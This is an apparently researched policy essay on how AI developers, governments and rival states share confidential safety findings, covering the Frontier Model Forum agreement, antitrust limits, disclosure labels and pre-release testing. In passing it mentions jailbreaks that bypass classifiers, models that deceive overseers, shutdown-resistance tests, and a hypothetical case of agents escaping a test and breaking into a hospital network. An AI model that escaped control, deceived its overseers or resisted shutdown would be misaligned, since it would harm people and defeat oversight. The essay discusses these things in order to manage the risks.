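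Confidential sharing is hardest when the finding is a dangerous capability that defenders must prepare for. Fixing one model does not remove the danger, because other developers will probably build models that can do the same thing. Hospitals, water companies and vaccine makers need time to prepare before that happens. A private warning gives them a head start, but it has to reach many organisations to be useful, and it will not stay secret for long once thousands of people know about it.

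In each case the reason for secrecy eventually no longer applies, so the warning should specify the event that ends the secrecy, such as a fix, a ban or the release of the model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six companies have a standing agreement for such warnings: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose biology tiers sort test results by audience. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* appeared in March 2025 and lists three categories of information:

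| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them | Likely attackers; their methods; technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons; hacking; acting autonomously |

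Sharing among members of the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, so a member can keep a jailbreak to itself without breaking the agreement. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. Members now use a private channel with legal and technical protections that the Forum designed. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, preparing for incidents and training a model to close a known safety gap.

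These limits work better for some findings than for others. A company that receives a jailbreak has little use for it except to defend its own models or attack someone else's. But a company that learns a rival's unreleased model can run a hacking campaign for days also learns that it is behind. Its managers will still know this when they next decide where to spend money, even if the agreement forbids them to use the information.

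The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

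Outsiders cannot check any of this. The update contains no count of warnings, no example of a weakness that one company found and another fixed, and no figure for how long a fix took. Readers cannot tell how often the six companies exchange warnings, or whether one company supplies most of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum has since published the list of permitted uses, which helps, but no evidence of results.

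The agreement also leaves out developers whose models may have the same weaknesses, including xAI and the Chinese companies. The Forum plans a trial with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments. Its mandate has included governments since it was founded in 2023, so progress with them has been slow.

The Frontier Model Forum told a government workshop in May that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, so a company that warns the Forum about an incident may still have to report it to a government.

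### What competition law allows

Competitors that talk privately can get into legal trouble. American antitrust law and its European equivalent forbid agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and an exchange of information can be evidence of such an agreement or, in some cases, an offence in itself. The riskiest subjects are prices, future products and planned output.

Most safety warnings can avoid these subjects. This invented one does:

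> A technique gets past our biology classifier in about one attempt in ten. It also works on at least two other companies' models. We've attached three examples. Please test your models and tell us by Friday whether you need more time before we publish.

The developer would create a problem by adding, "We will fix this in the model we are launching in March, and we will delay that launch if you delay yours." The first half reveals a product plan. The second proposes that competitors jointly delay their products, which may violate antitrust law even if the motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept this defense. AI companies that want to slow down together would face much less legal risk if a government required it or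 Congress passed an exemption.

Antitrust law is more permissive about sharing security information. In 2014 the two federal agencies that enforce it said it should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and a temporary 2015 law explicitly exempted companies that share it. A report of a jailbreak that helps someone hack fairly clearly counts as cyber threat information. It is less clear whether a report of a jailbreak that helps someone misuse biology counts, or a report that a model deceives its overseers.

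Export controls also limit sharing, because giving controlled technical information to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in California. In June, the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under both sets of rules (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's members would benefit from generous rules, but the request is reasonable. A lawyer who is unsure will usually tell an engineer to say nothing, and the government could often prevent this by publishing a few pages of examples.

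Developers can mostly comply with competition law and protect commercial secrets by removing the same details from a warning. Leaving out launch dates, prices, compute and training methods makes the warning legally safer and less useful to a rival. Meeting both aims is hardest when the finding is a capability of an unreleased model, because the warning itself reveals a future product. The developer can send that warning to a government first and to competitors when the model is released.

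### Labels that limit onward sharing

Anyone who receives a warning needs to know who else may see it. Computer security teams indicate this with the *Traffic Light Protocol*, a set of labels maintained by an international association of incident response teams. AI developers could use it unchanged.

| Label | Who may see it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the named people who received it | The full text of a jailbreak that still works on five models |
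| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Signs that an attacker is trying to steal model weights |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | A flaw in a tool that business customers have installed |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | A general description of a new kind of attack |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A notice published after the fix |

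The labels have no legal force by themselves, though a contract can add penalties. Companies follow them because those that don't will stop receiving warnings. The labels also limit only who may see a finding. A rival's safety team could follow an AMBER+STRICT label and still pass the finding to colleagues who build models, if someone decided those colleagues needed it. A separate rule on permitted uses, like the Forum's, is meant to prevent that.

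People tend to choose a stricter label than they need, for the same reasons that officials overclassify. If a developer sends a jailbreak marked RED to one person at each company, that person cannot show it to the engineer who would fix it. Labeling each part separately is better, as governments do with each paragraph of a classified document. The prompt can be AMBER+STRICT, while a sentence such as "Check whether your classifier reads text inside images" can be GREEN. A recipient who needs to share more widely than the label allows can ask the sender, so every warning should name someone who will answer quickly.

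### Reporting capabilities to governments

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability may not know which part of a government to tell. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearinghouse to solve this problem in the United States. A *finder*, such as a developer or an independent researcher, would report evidence of a capability to a *coordinator* in the government. Before the public learned of the capability, the coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to *defenders*, which are agencies and companies that can act on them.

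The idea is loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but while a software maker repairs its own product, defenders who hear that a model can attack power companies would mostly have to strengthen the power companies. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a developer discovers before release that its model has a hacking ability, and the government and AI companies use the same ability to find and close security holes in critical infrastructure. In the other, an improved open-source tool for designing biological molecules makes pathogen design easier. Nobody can recall a tool that people have already downloaded, so governments track the progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

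Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies might therefore report too much, to protect themselves from liability, or too little, for fear that legal protections won't cover their reports. An office that collects evidence of the most dangerous things AI can do would also be an obvious target for spies. It could reduce this risk by recording who holds the details instead of storing all of them.

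In June 2026 the president ordered the Treasury to form a narrower channel, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its task is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get patches to the people who need them. Developers can send it flaws their models have found, but it has no role in handling a report that a model has become good at planning a biological attack.

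The order also set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Because the test is classified, developers cannot train their models for it, but the public also cannot know what makes a model qualify.

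Later that month, Anthropic announced the end of the export controls on Fable 5, which the government had imposed after learning of Amazon's jailbreak. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, submit the resulting safeguards for independent testing, and send the government its threat reports before publishing them. Anthropic and Amazon both belong to the Forum, but Anthropic did not explain in its account how the finding reached the government. It would be useful to know whether the Forum's channel played any part, because a company that expects a private warning about its model to lead to a ban has a reason to want fewer warnings.

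California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use of their models, every quarter or on another reasonable schedule they propose in writing. Both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. Its anonymised annual reports will cover incidents but not the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many companies reported a serious internal risk.

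Reports that companies volunteer to federal agencies are less certain to be protected, because a company can't be sure how an agency or court will apply the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for commercial information. Meserole asked Congress to clarify this too.

### Testing by government institutes

Governments can also test models themselves, mainly through Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Developers take part voluntarily, and in 2026 they found that a government could discourage them from doing so.

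Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute, though comparable American organisations did get access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' finding that this was the first major model that the institute did not get before launch.

Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said the aim was to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic declined to comment,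 so it is an inference that this request explains its decision. Only weeks earlier, the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, though that would fit the policy if American officials had tested it first.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether this would last, he said that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that testing should be compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would be hard to apply to a model that only American organisations can use.

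A developer in Anthropic's position could at least have told readers what was missing. It might have written, "The British institute has not tested this model, because the US government asked us to wait." If it could not give the reason, it could still have published the first half of that sentence.

### Sharing between allied institutes

Britain and the United States belong to an international network of government AI institutes. Most of these institutes have no frontier developer in their own country and depend on others for evidence. The British and American institutes have the best access, and they have good reasons to share some of their evidence and withhold some.

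Test methods, reporting standards and definitions of an incident are the easiest to exchange. They reveal little about any one model, and results from different countries are easier to compare if everyone measures the same thing. Working attacks, weapon-relevant details and developers' training methods should normally stay with those who already hold them, since each new holder adds a risk of leaks and few members could use them.

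An institute needs to decide case by case whether to share results from tests before release. An ally may need to know that a coming model can break into hospital networks, but sharing that result would also reveal an unreleased product, and the developer may have provided access on the condition that the institute kept it secret. An institute that breaks such a condition could lose access to the next model. It should therefore agree with developers in advance on a short warning it may pass to allies, such as "A model due within two months can attack weakly defended networks without help."

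### Sharing between rival states

Rivals can have a common interest in safety too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental explosion would have endangered both countries. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for AI research with the same property. They consider four risks of joint work: it could make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than one's own country, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

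| Area | What could go wrong | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware or security; a back door lets one side fake compliance | Easier |
| Shared protocols and best practices | A country pushes standards that favour its own companies | Easier |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing power and software | A rival uses it to build dangerous systems | Harder |
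| Evaluations | Tests for weapon-related abilities reveal national security information | Harder |

Protocols leak little because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Verification also leaks little if the two sides agree beforehand on exactly what to measure. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Developing verification tools in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would make a back door harder to hide.

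Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but leave its benefits for others to study, so the least risky areas may not be the most valuable. They do not advise against working together on evaluations. Two rivals could, for instance, compare how they test models for shutdown resistance without discussing weapons.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be valuable even if it carried very little information. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked. A message giving the time and the addresses involved, and confirming that the company had stopped the agents, would help the hospital and reveal almost nothing about the model. But a government could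 also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other government would want evidence, and the best evidence would be logs full of capability secrets. The two governments could agree in advance which few log entries would be enough.

### Does private sharing replace public accountability?

Critics can fairly object that private channels let a company claim to have acted responsibly when outsiders can't check. A developer can say it has informed its peers and the authorities, and the authorities can say they are looking into it, but the public can't tell whether anything changed. Ruberry reports growing concern about the lack of transparency around the US government's framework for AI security. Legislators can be shut out as well. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argued that his committee must see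 evidence that lets it judge the risks to the country.

The main defense of confidentiality is that companies would otherwise share much of this information with nobody. According to the Forum's brief, sharing soon loses its value if companies fear that it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors. This argument is plausible for a working jailbreak or details about an active attacker, but much less convincing for the number of warnings a company sent last year, which would help neither attackers nor rivals.

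A private channel should therefore leave a public record. The Forum could publish a statement like this invented one each year:

Members sent 41 warnings: 29 about vulnerabilities, 9 about threats and 3 about capabilities. In 22 cases at least one other member found that it was affected. The median time to a fix was 16 days. Six weaknesses remain unfixed after 90 days. We have published 18 of the warnings and will review the rest in June.

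Because the Forum has only six members, it would have to avoid breaking the figures down by company or month, but annual totals would not identify any member. An auditor could check the totals against the underlying messages. Governments could do the same for the reports they receive and let a few legislators read the originals in confidence.

Even a good record of this kind would not tell people what they need to know about a particular danger. If a model can help attack water supplies, the companies that run them may need the details in private, but the people who drink the water are entitled to know that the danger exists and who is dealing with it. A developer that sends a confidential warning should publish those two facts at the same time, unless revealing that the danger exists would lead attackers to an unfixed weakness.
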